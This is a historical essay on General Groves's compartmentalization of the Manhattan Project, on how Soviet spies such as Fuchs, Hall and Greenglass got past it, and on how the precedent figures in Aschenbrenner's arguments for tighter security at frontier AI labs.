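# General Groves's Compartmentalization of the Manhattan Project as a Model for AI Lab Security

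## How Groves divided knowledge, and what it cost

The Manhattan Project was the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Its commander, General Leslie Groves, ran it on the principle of compartmentalization, which meant that each person should know only the secrets their work required. Since 2024, writers on artificial intelligence have cited the project both for and against stricter secrecy at frontier AI labs, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models. These labs have to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them and has suitable computers can run the model. They also have to protect algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for training better or cheaper models. The comparison with the Manhattan Project rests mainly on the fact that in both cases a large staff must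 use the secrets every day to do its job, so nobody can simply lock them in a safe.

Groves took charge on September 17, 1942, three months after a civilian agency handed the bomb work to the Army. Two materials could sustain a bomb's explosive chain reaction. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the rare uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, and reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium, an artificial element. A laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, designed the weapons. The uranium bomb fired one piece of uranium into another, like a gun. Plutonium would have gone off too early in a gun, so the laboratory turned to implosion, which sets off the bomb by squeezing its core with shaped explosives. Implosion became the main design secret of Los Alamos. University laboratories, above all the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, did supporting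 research.

*Security and Secrecy* (2014), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $2 billion and describes Groves as the only person who knew all of it. According to his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), his planners expected to hire 2,500 people for one Oak Ridge plant, which separated uranium with giant magnets, but ended with more than 24,000 on the payroll. The blog Isegoria reprints long extracts from the memoir in *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his part* (2025) and later posts.

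### The rule and its machinery

The rule predated Groves. In 1940, after American physicists had begun withholding their own papers on fission, the National Defense Research Committee, a civilian body that put scientists to work on weapons, resolved that nobody should receive classified information beyond what a particular task required. According to Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the committee's leaders wanted to convince the Army and Navy that professors could keep secrets. The committee's secretary later judged such rigid division unnecessary, though probably useful in winning the services' trust. Groves testified in 1954 that he had never dealt with security matters before the bomb project. The Army extended the rule, which was made chiefly for research groups, to nearly everything else, including construction and purchasing.

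Vincent Jones described how compartmentalization worked in the Army's official history (1985), and the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* reproduces his account. A person could have classified information only if he needed it for his job, and then only the amount "necessary for him to execute his function." This need-to-know test applied regardless of rank or clearance. Passing vetting, the check of someone's background and loyalties before granting access, was therefore not enough by itself to entitle a person to a particular piece of information.

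Regulations also directed managers to organize employees into small teams as far as possible, each on its own phase of the work, and to forbid them to inspect or discuss what other teams were doing. The Army broke up the blueprints of the production plants and distributed the pieces so that each holder would learn as little as possible about the whole. Its equipment orders barred firms from manufacturing and assembling an item in the same place. Plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers, because one large order might have revealed what the materials were for. In correspondence, Los Alamos was called Site Y, plutonium was called 94, and the physicist Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, was called A. H. Comas.

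Jones relates that most workers did not know exactly what their own building produced. Officials at the electromagnetic plant went further and gave employees a plausible but false account of the process and the product. Groves also refused to let unions organize the operating staff of any plant that made uranium-235. He wrote, in a passage that Isegoria reprints, that a union representative would necessarily have gained detailed knowledge of the whole and would not have been under his complete control.

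Groves later called compartmentalization "the very heart of security." Each man, he wrote, should know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else." The first half of that rule is less often remembered but matters as much as the second, because it commits the commander to supplying whatever the job requires, and somebody has to decide what that is. The decision is fairly easy inside a factory but harder between two research laboratories, because a scientist often cannot tell which of another group's results will be useful until after seeing them.

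For exchanges between sites, the Army used written agreements that specified what two sites could share and how. Anything outside an agreement required special permission from Groves or from the district engineer, the officer who administered the project under him. The most important agreement came in June 1943, when Groves met Compton and Oppenheimer to decide how Chicago and Los Alamos would share information. They agreed that the sites should exchange only data that would benefit the work at both. They listed in detail what could and could not be shared, and the forbidden categories included production reactors, military weapons and the schedules for various developments. They also named the individuals at each site who could take part, and limited the channels to formal reports, secret correspondence and visits. For the most sensitive matters, and wherever there was serious doubt, Oppenheimer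 or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago in person.

Taken literally, the June test is stricter than need to know. A fact that Los Alamos badly needed would fail it if that fact did nothing for Chicago. Plutonium schedules are the obvious example, since the bomb designers had to plan around the date they would have plutonium. The signatories wrote that they wanted exchange to be as rapid and effective as possible, but Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, worried that the terms were not liberal enough. Within weeks, Oppenheimer and the physicist Edward Teller were troubled by the poor liaison with other sites.

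### The exception at Los Alamos

Groves first intended to put the Los Alamos scientists in uniform. Many of those Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected strongly, and Groves gave way, though he reserved the right to militarize the laboratory later. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes the bargain that followed, in which Oppenheimer insisted that people inside the laboratory must be able to talk freely to each other and conceded that this meant tight controls against leaks to the outside.

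By June 1943 Oppenheimer had written the internal rules. Anyone could see a document if reading it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. Group leaders could give a person access to specific information, and division leaders could give anyone with a clearance general access by writing a recommendation. Oppenheimer put no formal limits on conversation and only appealed to people to think before speaking. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, reads the policy as an attempt at a middle ground between the total exchange that most of the scientists preferred and Groves's demands. Access still depended on whether it would benefit the work, but scientists close to the work made that judgment, and the policy favored disclosure.

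The laboratory also held a weekly colloquium on its technical problems. Groves complained that participants discussed too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that the colloquium raised morale. They compromised by admitting scientific staff and excluding technicians and other non-staff. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at Chicago and Oak Ridge, although the Department of Energy notes that this information was vital to Los Alamos.

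In return Groves got tight security around the site, which was an Army post. A fence nine and a half feet high, with alarms and floodlights, enclosed the technical area, and a second fence enclosed the town around it. From December 1943 censors read all correspondence except official mail. Until the fall of 1944 residents could leave the immediate vicinity only in an emergency, and after that Santa Fe and Albuquerque remained off limits. Scientists could visit other sites only with Oppenheimer's authorization and clearance from the security office. Discipline was more relaxed inside the fence, where night patrols picked up an average of about thirty unsecured documents a week.

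So the laboratory with the project's most valuable design knowledge was also where that knowledge circulated most freely. The fence and the censors could stop a careless letter, but they offered much less protection against people with legitimate access who passed secrets on, and the Soviet Union had such people at Los Alamos.

### The dispute over delay

Compartmentalization drew more criticism than any other part of the security system. The most serious charge came from Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who had been among the first to urge secrecy about fission. He told a Senate committee in December 1945 that the bomb could have come eighteen months earlier. Americans had not put two and two together and seen that they could produce enough uranium-235, he said, because "the two two's were in a different compartment." British scientists, who did not work under such rules, made the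 connection and informed Washington in mid-1941. Szilard said that if the Americans had reached the same conclusion in the fall of 1940, they would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe.

Groves cannot be blamed for this delay, because the fall of 1940 was two years before his appointment. In the fuller testimony that Quist prints, Szilard said that compartmentalization began in November 1940, before the Army was involved, and that the Army was if anything preferable to deal with. The charge is more interesting as a criticism of compartmentalization itself, but the figure of eighteen months looks high. The British message came eight or nine months after the fall of 1940, and even counting to October 1941, when President Roosevelt ordered the work expedited, gives a loss of about a year. The eighteen-month figure assumes that an earlier insight would also have led to faster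 decisions and construction afterwards, which nobody can check.

The eighteen-month figure is best treated as one well-placed participant's guess, since historians have done little to support it. Jones reports it as the view of a vociferous critic and does not adopt it. Quist accepts that compartmentalization significantly delayed progress in at least one instance, but he relies on testimony from Szilard and from Ross Gunn, a Naval Research Laboratory scientist who had his own grievance.

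A better case, which did arise under Groves, is thermal diffusion, a method of enriching uranium that works because its lighter and heavier forms tend to drift apart between a hot surface and a cold one. The Navy had developed the method, and Groves knew by December 1942 that a Navy pilot plant was running, but the Manhattan Project did not take it up until 1944. Szilard testified that the idea reached Oppenheimer because at least two scientists deliberately broke the rules and told Los Alamos what the Navy was doing. Oppenheimer's people then officially requested information they already had. Meanwhile, Gunn had been asking the Manhattan Project for information through an admiral, and apparently never received any.

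Groves remembered it differently. In the memoir extracts on Isegoria, he writes that Oppenheimer suggested in June 1944 that thermal diffusion might serve as a first step, with its slightly enriched product feeding the other plants. Groves could not explain why nobody had thought of this a year before, and supposed that everyone had been looking for a single process to do the entire job. He may well be right, but compartmentalization could still have contributed to the delay. The Navy team understood thermal diffusion but knew little of the Army's plants, so it was poorly placed to discover that the two could be combined. Quist writes that secrecy in general leads to wrong decisions when need-to-know restrictions keep facts from the people deciding. An Army representative told senators that the thermal diffusion plant had shortened the war by one week, but no one knows how much more time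 an earlier start would have saved.

The episode also shows that practice was looser than the regulations. Szilard said that scientists from different sites would drop into his office and tell him things he was not supposed to know, asking only that he not reveal his source to the Army. People therefore somewhat overstate both the harm and the protection the rule provided, since scientists were quietly evading it.

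Edward Condon, a prominent physicist from Westinghouse, left Los Alamos after a month in protest at compartmentalization, which he said meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back." His complaint is awkward for Groves because Los Alamos was the most open site in the project. British scientists who arrived in late 1942 thought the existing divisions made efficient work impossible, and were surprised to learn that Groves planned more. They soon found that the Americans also used the policy as an excuse to withhold information from their British allies. Compton, whose complaint was milder, suggested in December 1942 that more responsible people should work outside the compartments altogether.

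James Franck, a German-born physicist, gave perhaps the fairest verdict of any participant. He told a Chicago conference in September 1945 that the Army officers had been unrelenting and that "in all honesty, we have to admit that they had to be," but that the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time. He gave no figure for that loss, and he conceded only that secrecy in general was necessary, not that every restriction was justified.

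Groves denied that compartmentalization did any net harm. He maintained that it greatly improved efficiency by making people "stick to their knitting." At the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance, he explained that he had not told even the laboratory heads about the whole project because it contained too much of scientific interest, and they would have been "frittering from one thing to another." A commander with a deadline has reason to fear this, but Groves offered no comparison to support his claim about efficiency, and one of his own stories suggests the opposite. He once spoke for five or ten minutes to some two thousand construction workers at Oak Ridge and told them that their work was extremely important to the war, without saying what it was for. According to the extracts on Isegoria, progress reports then showed a rise in efficiency of well over 10 percent. If so little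 information helped that much, withholding it had been reducing efficiency, though Groves got the improvement without revealing any secret.

*Groves and the Scientists*, by the historian Stanley Goldberg (1995), observes that popular histories had emphasized the scientists' virtuoso performance, whereas Groves understood that their contribution was crucial but only one of many critical components. This bears on the dispute over delay, because freer talk among physicists saves time only where physics is the bottleneck. Szilard saw the project from the laboratories, where compartmentalization hurt most, but the bottleneck was often elsewhere. The gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, for example, depended on a porous metal barrier that nobody could manufacture satisfactorily until late 1944. Groves considered this the most serious problem the plant faced throughout, and some $200 million had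 gone into construction and equipment before the first unit could run.

### The safety scare at Oak Ridge

Compartmentalization risked accidents as well as delay. The electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge carried out the final enrichment of uranium, and part of the process dissolved highly enriched uranium in water. Water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily, so an amount that is harmless as dry metal can start a chain reaction when dissolved. The radiation could kill anyone nearby, though the solution would not explode like a bomb. The people who understood this danger best were at Los Alamos, and compartmentalization restricted what they could tell the staff at Oak Ridge.

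Harold Urey, a chemist who had led research on uranium separation, told the Senate in 1945 that the plant's staff learned of the danger only because a Los Alamos scientist happened to visit before the solutions went into production. Richard Feynman, then a young Los Alamos physicist, gave his own account in *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985). Quist is not convinced the danger was real. J. M. Googin told him in 1988 that the plant's staff had known about chain reactions and had designed their equipment accordingly. According to this account, the visitor only suggested a larger safety margin, which the plant adopted, and later measurements showed that the original equipment would have been safe.

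Quist himself cites Feynman's book as a contrary account, and the conflict is hard to resolve. Googin was speaking more than forty years after the event. Urey spoke within months of the war's end, but he was among the scientists arguing in public about the project's secrecy. Even if Googin is right about the equipment, the extra margin came from a chance visit. Under need to know, Oak Ridge should have received the information routinely, since nobody needs it more than the operator of the tank. If anything failed, it was the duty to supply information, probably because people who did not know about a hazard could hardly ask about it, and those who did know had no standing permission to volunteer the facts.

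### Congress

Groves applied the rule to people above him as well as below him. No one was to have access by virtue of office alone, and he expressly applied this to members of Congress. Keeping Congress uninformed was easy while the project could be funded with money already voted for the Army's engineers. It became harder once the estimate for fiscal year 1945 reached at least $600 million. Roosevelt then told Secretary of War Henry Stimson and two colleagues to brief the leaders of both parties.

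On February 18, 1944, they met three leaders of the House, explained the project's history, its cost and the likely power of the weapon, and received a promise to steer the appropriation through committee without disclosing its purpose. Four senators received the same briefing in June. These seven legislators kept nearly all their colleagues ignorant. Most members accepted the assurance that the work was secret and necessary, but Jones records that Albert Engel of Michigan did not. In February 1945 Engel, a member of the House Appropriations Committee who had heard rumors of extravagance and waste, demanded to inspect the sites before he approved any more money. Stimson and one of Engel's committee colleagues talked him out of objecting on the House floor, but only by promising him a visit to some of the outlying installations.

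Quist infers that Groves may have intended his controls all along to prevent interference as well as espionage. Kenneth Nichols, who had been Groves's chief deputy, recalled telling the Secretary of the Air Force in 1950 that nobody could set up another Manhattan Project in peacetime, in particular because of "the degree of secrecy that is essential to avoid interference with any such command." The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) lists minimal notification of Congress among the practices that later secret programs inherited from the project. Five members of the House Appropriations Committee, including Engel, finally toured Oak Ridge in May 1945, under Groves's careful guidance, and left satisfied that the money had been well spent. No comparable Senate delegation saw a site until after Japan's surrender.

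## How Soviet spies got past the system

The Manhattan Project's internal history, which the Federation of American Scientists publicized in 2014, records more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorized people, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage. Most of the leaks came from careless talk. In 1943, for example, several Protestant clergymen in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235, and agents traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

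Investigators never traced any sabotage to the enemy. Somebody drove nails through the power cables of the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, but Jones's official history, in the National Counterintelligence Center version, blames disgruntled employees. No German or Japanese spying came to light either, but this is limited evidence that the system worked. Wellerstein points out in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013) that Germany's failure to build a bomb is weak evidence of ignorance, because German officials might have had information and not believed it. German intelligence was also a poor opponent. John Earl Haynes, a historian of Soviet espionage, says in the Nuclear Museum's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017) that German agents in the United States sent their reports through a radio operator who was working for the FBI.

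Soviet intelligence was far more capable, and the Americans paid it less attention. Haynes ranks it fourth among American wartime priorities, behind Germany, Japan and Italy.

### The contacts the Army broke up

Security officers stopped some Soviet spying. Joseph Weinberg, a physicist at Berkeley, took notes on his work to Steve Nelson, the chief Communist organizer in the San Francisco area, and offered his help. The FBI had bugged Nelson's house. The Berkeley laboratory dismissed the employees it suspected, and the Army drafted those it could and put them in harmless posts where it could watch them. In Chicago, the FBI was following Arthur Adams, an officer of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, when he met Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at the Metallurgical Laboratory. Hiskey held a reserve commission, so the Army called him up and sent him to northern Canada, where officers found highly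 classified material in his baggage.

The officers did not wait for proof that would stand up in court because, as Haynes told the Nuclear Museum, they cared more about stopping the loss of secrets than about convicting anyone. In both cities they found each scientist by watching a known Communist or a known Soviet officer until the scientist turned up. Compartmentalization may have limited what these scientists could give away, but it did not expose them.

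The same method failed at Los Alamos because the spies there used couriers whom nobody was watching. Wellerstein (2015) explains in *Why spy?* that a courier spared the weapons scientists and the Soviet officials, who were both closely watched, from having to meet. The most important courier was Harry Gold, an inconspicuous chemist from Philadelphia. Groves's officers tapped telephones and read mail, but caught no spy at Los Alamos. In 1944 the project's internal history still stated that prompt action had "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information." Aftergood (2014) brought this passage to light in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*.

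Jones writes that counterintelligence learned of the Los Alamos spying in the late summer of 1945, but later evidence points to 1949 and 1950. His history appeared ten years before the government released the Soviet cables that its codebreakers had read. It leaves out Theodore Hall and dates the start of Klaus Fuchs's spying to June 1945, more than a year too late.

### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs, a German theoretical physicist, joined the German Communist Party in 1930 and fled to England three years later. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Klaus Fuchs*, Britain interned him as a German in 1940, then released him, and he joined the British bomb project in May 1941. Soon after becoming a British citizen in August 1942, he was passing the project's secrets to the GRU. He reached New York with a British delegation in late 1943, worked on gaseous diffusion, and began meeting Gold early in 1944. That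 August he moved to the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, where he worked on implosion and calculated how large an explosion the bomb would produce. After the move, he and Gold lost contact for some months because neither knew how to find the other. Soviet intelligence found Fuchs again when he visited his sister.

Fuchs gave Moscow the key information on implosion and a sketch of the bomb showing its components and important dimensions, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of the historian David Holloway's book of the same name. By June 1945 he had supplied a detailed description. He also reported that a gun-type bomb would not work with plutonium because some of its atoms split spontaneously. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says this was totally new to the Soviet physicists, who had no plutonium of their own to measure.

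A need-to-know rule could not have kept implosion from Fuchs, because implosion was his job. Vetting should have stopped him, but Britain vouched for the members of its mission, and Groves's officers took its word. The Army normally investigated scientists more closely if they had recently come from abroad, especially from Axis territory. Fuchs fitted that description, but he arrived as the representative of an ally. An American investigation might not have discovered that he had joined the Communist Party in Germany before Hitler took power, although he had once been open about his politics.

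Fuchs's behavior gave no sign that he was a spy, and his colleagues were astonished when they found out. In the confession that Wellerstein quotes, he said he had set up "two separate compartments" in his mind, one that let him make friends freely and one that guarded against exposure.

Venona, an Army codebreaking project, finally exposed Fuchs. The Army had been working on Soviet cables since 1943, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Espionage* (2014). The Soviet services enciphered them with one-time pads, sheets of random key that make a message unbreakable as long as no sheet is used twice. The Soviets had reused some, and the codebreaker Meredith Gardner first broke into the traffic in December 1946. In 1949, weeks after the first Soviet test, the codebreakers read a 1944 message showing that information about the bomb had gone to Moscow, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Only a few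 senior scientists had worked first at Columbia University in New York and then at Los Alamos, so the FBI soon identified Fuchs. He confessed to a British interrogator in January 1950 and served nine years of a fourteen-year sentence.

### Theodore Hall

Hall graduated from Harvard at eighteen. His professors recommended him for Los Alamos, and in 1944 he became the youngest scientist there, despite being a young Communist. He first helped determine how much uranium a bomb needed, then ran implosion experiments.

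Hall volunteered to spy, so there was no suspicious approach for anyone to notice. On leave in New York in October 1944, around his nineteenth birthday, he went looking for Soviet intelligence and had some trouble finding it. He gave Sergey Kurnakov, who wrote on military affairs for a Soviet paper, a report on the Los Alamos scientists and the basic science of implosion. He later supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. His first courier was his college roommate, Saville Sax, and his second was Lona Cohen, an American working for Soviet intelligence.

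The mail censors did not catch Hall either. The Army revoked his clearance in June 1946 because of left-wing publications he received and a letter in which his sister-in-law joked about getting a bomb for Guy Fawkes Day, but it did not suspect him of spying. A Venona cable later identified Hall and Sax by name, and the FBI questioned Hall in 1951. He admitted nothing, Gold had never met him, and the government did not want to reveal in court that it was reading Soviet cables, so prosecutors never charged him. He spent much of his later career as a biophysicist in Cambridge, England. The public learned of his role only when the decrypts came out in 1995.

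Hall needed to know about implosion for the same reason Fuchs did, but he did not obviously need to know as much. Someone running one set of experiments could have worked from their specifications, without a description of the whole bomb. If the open discussion at Los Alamos helped the spies, it was probably in Hall's case, because it allowed a junior physicist to understand far more than his own part. It is hard to establish now how much he learned in conversation and how much from his own experiments. Stricter internal rules might have reduced what Hall could report, but Fuchs would still have had the design.

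### David Greenglass

Greenglass, an Army sergeant and machinist, worked on molds for the high-explosive lenses, which direct the blast inward onto the plutonium. The Army had assigned his unit of technicians to Los Alamos in August 1944 without prompting from Moscow. He and his wife Ruth had joined the Young Communist League the year before, but he hid or left out his Communist associations when he applied for clearance, and friends wrote him glowing references.

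Greenglass's brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, ran a large network of Soviet industrial and scientific spies. Army counterintelligence already knew Rosenberg was a Communist, so it was too risky for him to visit New Mexico. Greenglass's wife, Ruth, went instead and recruited her husband in November 1944. Nobody seems to have connected Rosenberg with Greenglass, who was a sergeant at Los Alamos. In mid-1945 Greenglass handed over a crude sketch and twelve pages of notes on the implosion bomb.

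The rule probably held Greenglass back to some extent, but its effect can't be separated from that of his limited training. He needed to know the shapes of the molds, not the physics, and the laboratory kept technicians out of its weekly colloquium. Many scientists who later examined his material thought it worthless. But Greenglass had dropped out of engineering school, and he might have produced equally crude notes even if he had attended every colloquium. And if his superiors had strictly enforced the rule, a man who made molds should not have been able to write twelve pages on the bomb.

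The FBI reached Greenglass in June 1950 through Gold, whom Fuchs had described to his interrogators. Greenglass confessed and testified against Rosenberg and his own sister, Ethel, and the government executed both of them in 1953. Greenglass left prison in 1960. He had sworn at the trial that Ethel typed up his notes, but decades later he said he did not remember whether she had and thought his wife had probably done it.

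### Koval, Seborer and McNutt

George Koval was a trained intelligence agent. He was born in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his family in 1932, earned an engineering degree in Moscow and returned to the United States for the GRU. Haynes says that Koval hid the degree, did very well on the Army's technical tests and reached the bomb project by luck. At Oak Ridge he worked in radiation safety, a job that tends to take people through many parts of a plant. From June 1945 he was in Dayton, Ohio, where he obtained information about the initiator, the polonium device that supplied the first neutrons to the implosion bomb. The FBI did not realize he was a spy until years after he left the country. Haynes warns that little has come out of the GRU's archives and that some of the story may be unreliable.

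The evidence on Oscar Seborer is weaker. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, identify him as a fourth spy at Los Alamos, where he served as an Army technician from 1944 to 1946. Their evidence includes a secondhand account from an FBI informant, who heard from a Communist lawyer in 1955 that Seborer, by then in Moscow, had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb." Seborer's job gave him only limited access, and Los Alamos National Laboratory still considers Fuchs by far the most damaging of its wartime spies.

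Russell McNutt, a civil engineer whom Rosenberg recruited, helped design the gaseous diffusion plant from an office in New York. Soviet civilian intelligence wanted him to move to Oak Ridge, but he refused, partly because he had invested in a summer resort in upstate New York.

### Vetting and the Oppenheimer clearance

Groves sometimes let people work on the project despite doubtful vetting results, and his best-known exception was Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. Oppenheimer had contributed money through Communist channels until the spring of 1942, and his wife and brother were former party members. In June 1943 Boris Pash, the Army's counterintelligence chief on the West Coast, reported that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party." Pash listed replacing him as one option but recommended keeping him under tight control. He proposed that Groves and the Army's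 intelligence chief warn Oppenheimer in person, and that bodyguards secretly watch him as well as protect him.

In July Groves ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared regardless of what his file contained, because Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project." Groves later wrote that no agency responsible only for military security would have approved the clearance. In a passage of his memoir that Jones quotes, he says that every security decision, including clearances, had to serve the completion of the bomb, and that speed was "paramount."

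As far as anyone knows, the gamble on Oppenheimer worked. Haynes told the Nuclear Museum that both Soviet intelligence services approached Oppenheimer and he brushed them off, until the KGB's New York station reported that he had become hostile. But Oppenheimer was not an ideal witness. In August 1943 he told security officers that a friend had acted as a go-between for Soviet intelligence. He would not name the friend, Haakon Chevalier, until Groves ordered him to, and his account changed over the years.

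Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass all had Communist ties, and so did Seborer's family. A strict bar on such people might have excluded the spies if investigators had found out about the ties. It would also have excluded Oppenheimer, who did not spy but about whom the Army knew more. Strictness alone would not have made up for how little the Army knew about the spies. Better investigation of Greenglass and Koval might have helped, since both had concealed facts that investigators could have checked.

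### How Moscow checked one source against another

For years the Soviet leadership was reluctant to believe its spies. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and later the bomb project, suspected that the reports were disinformation meant to lure the country into spending enormous sums on a weapon that would not work. A single source could not easily have removed that suspicion, but by 1945 Moscow had a senior physicist (Klaus Fuchs), a junior physicist (Theodore Hall) and a machinist (David Greenglass) all reporting on the same weapon. None of them seems to have known about the others, so their agreement was good evidence that the reports were genuine. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, probably used Fuchs's material to confirm Hall's.

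Compartmentalization reduces what one insider can betray, but an adversary with several insiders can combine their information and check it where it overlaps. Even Greenglass's poor notes may have helped check what the other two spies provided.

Soviet scientists still repeated much of the work. According to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books (1995), Yulii Khariton, who led the bomb's design, had his team verify everything because they could not be sure that Fuchs's description was reliable. Secrecy inside the Soviet project added to the labor because Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from. Instead, he suggested promising lines of research in seminars, which they attributed to remarkable scientific intuition, and left them to find the results themselves.

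The KGB also had a need-to-know rule, which should have kept its agents at the same site apart. In 1945, apparently short of couriers, it told Gold to visit Greenglass in Albuquerque during a trip to meet Fuchs. Because Fuchs and Greenglass had shared a courier, Fuchs's confession in 1950 led the FBI to Gold, then to Greenglass, and then to Rosenberg. Hall had separate couriers and escaped prosecution.

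### How much time the spies saved

The Army soon made public some of what the spies had delivered. On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released an official account by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth Report explained the physics of fission, named the main sites, and described in general terms the reactors that made plutonium and the methods that had worked for separating uranium-235. Soviet scientists used the report to choose among the possible routes to a bomb. It left out implosion, so from then on the spies' most distinctive contribution was the weapon design.

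The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. Carnegie Quarterly's best estimate is that, without intelligence about the American bomb, it could have built one in 1951 or 1952, roughly two to three years later. The Nuclear Museum cites experts who think Fuchs's information saved one to two years. Haynes gives no figure but argues that the spies showed Moscow which methods worked and spared it the failed approaches, so that it needed only a fraction of the American time, money and manpower. He exaggerates the time saved, since the Soviet crash program began in August 1945 and took four years, about as long as the Manhattan Project. The program was also large, with more than 600,000 people involved according to Soviet figures for 1951. Wellerstein thinks the saving is very difficult to quantify, because the Soviets redid the work independently and most of the labor in making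 a bomb goes into producing the uranium or plutonium.

The Soviet project's first obstacle was a shortage of uranium. Michael Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that a trust under Groves controlled 97 percent of the world's known supply, and that the shortage was among the factors that most slowed the Soviets. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that in 1945 Soviet investigators found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in Germany, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year on the first experimental reactor. That reactor started in December 1946, and the first one built to produce plutonium did not run until June 1948. Kurchatov had promised a bomb in 1947, but the date slipped despite the information Fuchs had sent. Jill Gibson (2025) writes in *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies* that Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass enabled the Soviet success. That claim seems too strong, because the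 project spent most of its effort on mines and plants.

The design still mattered, because plutonium is of little use without a way to detonate it. Without Fuchs, Soviet physicists would have discovered the problem of spontaneous fission only after making some plutonium, and would have had to start work on implosion then. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American bomb because they were under pressure to finish quickly. Having the design let them test a bomb little more than a year after the production reactor started. The alternative was a uranium gun bomb, but the Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, which fits the estimate of a first test in 1951 or 1952.

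## How the precedent is used in arguments about AI

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay on the future of AI. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, by about 2027, and far more capable systems soon after. In the chapter "Lock Down the Labs," he argued that the American companies building AGI were practically handing their secrets to the Chinese government. People who want wartime secrecy in AI often start from this chapter.

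### The case for locking down the labs

The argument begins with the model weights, the file that makes up a finished model. Anyone who copies that file gets the product of all the money and labor that went into it. Aschenbrenner concedes that this did not matter much in 2024, since a stolen copy of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, would have done little for China without the methods used to build it. He fears that China could steal a later model that can do AI research by itself and run many copies of it to improve its own systems, which would eliminate any American lead.

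He argues that algorithmic secrets needed protection sooner because the labs were already inventing the methods they would use to build AGI. He estimates that these secrets are worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. By his estimate, better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, which compounds to 10 in two years and 100 in four. By comparison, American export controls on AI chips raise Chinese costs perhaps threefold. The arithmetic is correct, but it overstates what a thief gains if the thief would have discovered the same methods or read about them anyway.

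According to Aschenbrenner, thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or compartmentalization. He thinks that only dozens of people at a lab "need to know" the details of a given breakthrough, though more need the general idea. He also argues that such secrets can be protected, pointing out that some trading firms keep their advantage even though an employee could give all of it away in an hour's conversation. His figures are an insider's estimates, and he does not explain how he arrived at them.

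Aschenbrenner's last premise is that only a government project can stop a determined state. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought that even after a private crash program, China could probably steal the weights of an AGI if it made the theft its top priority. A government can investigate employees, imprison leakers and call on the National Security Agency (NSA). But the Manhattan Project gives this premise little support, since the Army ran Los Alamos and spies still stole the bomb design. Aschenbrenner may be right that private labs cannot prevent such a theft, but it does not follow that a government can.

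He proposes that data centers have no connection to outside networks and be as well guarded as the most secure military bases. All researchers would work in SCIFs, the sealed rooms where American officials handle highly classified material. They would undergo intensive vetting, constant monitoring and "rigid information siloing." This siloing is compartmentalization, and it would be stricter than what Groves imposed at Los Alamos. Nobody could run code without approval from several people, and the NSA or a similar agency would keep attacking the system to find its weaknesses.

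Aschenbrenner accepts that this would slow research, but he argues that America is better off with labs that work at 90 percent speed and keep their results than with labs that work at full speed and have everything stolen. He treats the slowdown as a national problem because no single company will accept it while its competitors do not. His comparison assumes that the measures work. If one well-placed insider can still take the methods out, the country's research slows and its secrets are stolen anyway.

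### Szilard, Fermi and the graphite

Aschenbrenner relies on Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* for his history. He never mentions Groves or the Soviet spies at Los Alamos. His main example comes from 1940, when physicists were looking for a moderator, a material that would slow the neutrons in a reactor without absorbing too many of them. The leading candidates were graphite and heavy water, and heavy water was scarce.

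Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist at Columbia University, measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, and the figure was encouragingly low. His colleague Leo Szilard asked him not to publish it. Fermi lost his temper but, as Szilard remembered it, agreed after George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, also advised against publication. In January 1941 Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, measured a much higher absorption, and the German project chose heavy water. According to Aschenbrenner, the Germans had no published figure to correct Bothe's, and the mistake "ultimately doomed" their effort.

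Szilard obtained a ban on publication two years before Groves took charge. Fermi's colleagues still knew the result, so the story supports withholding publication, not dividing knowledge inside a laboratory. By Aschenbrenner's own account, the leading AI labs had already stopped publishing. An earlier attempt also showed how fragile a voluntary ban can be. According to OSTI, the Department of Energy's scientific information office, Szilard urged the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie to delay publishing his fission results in 1939. Joliot-Curie refused, and the effort largely collapsed.

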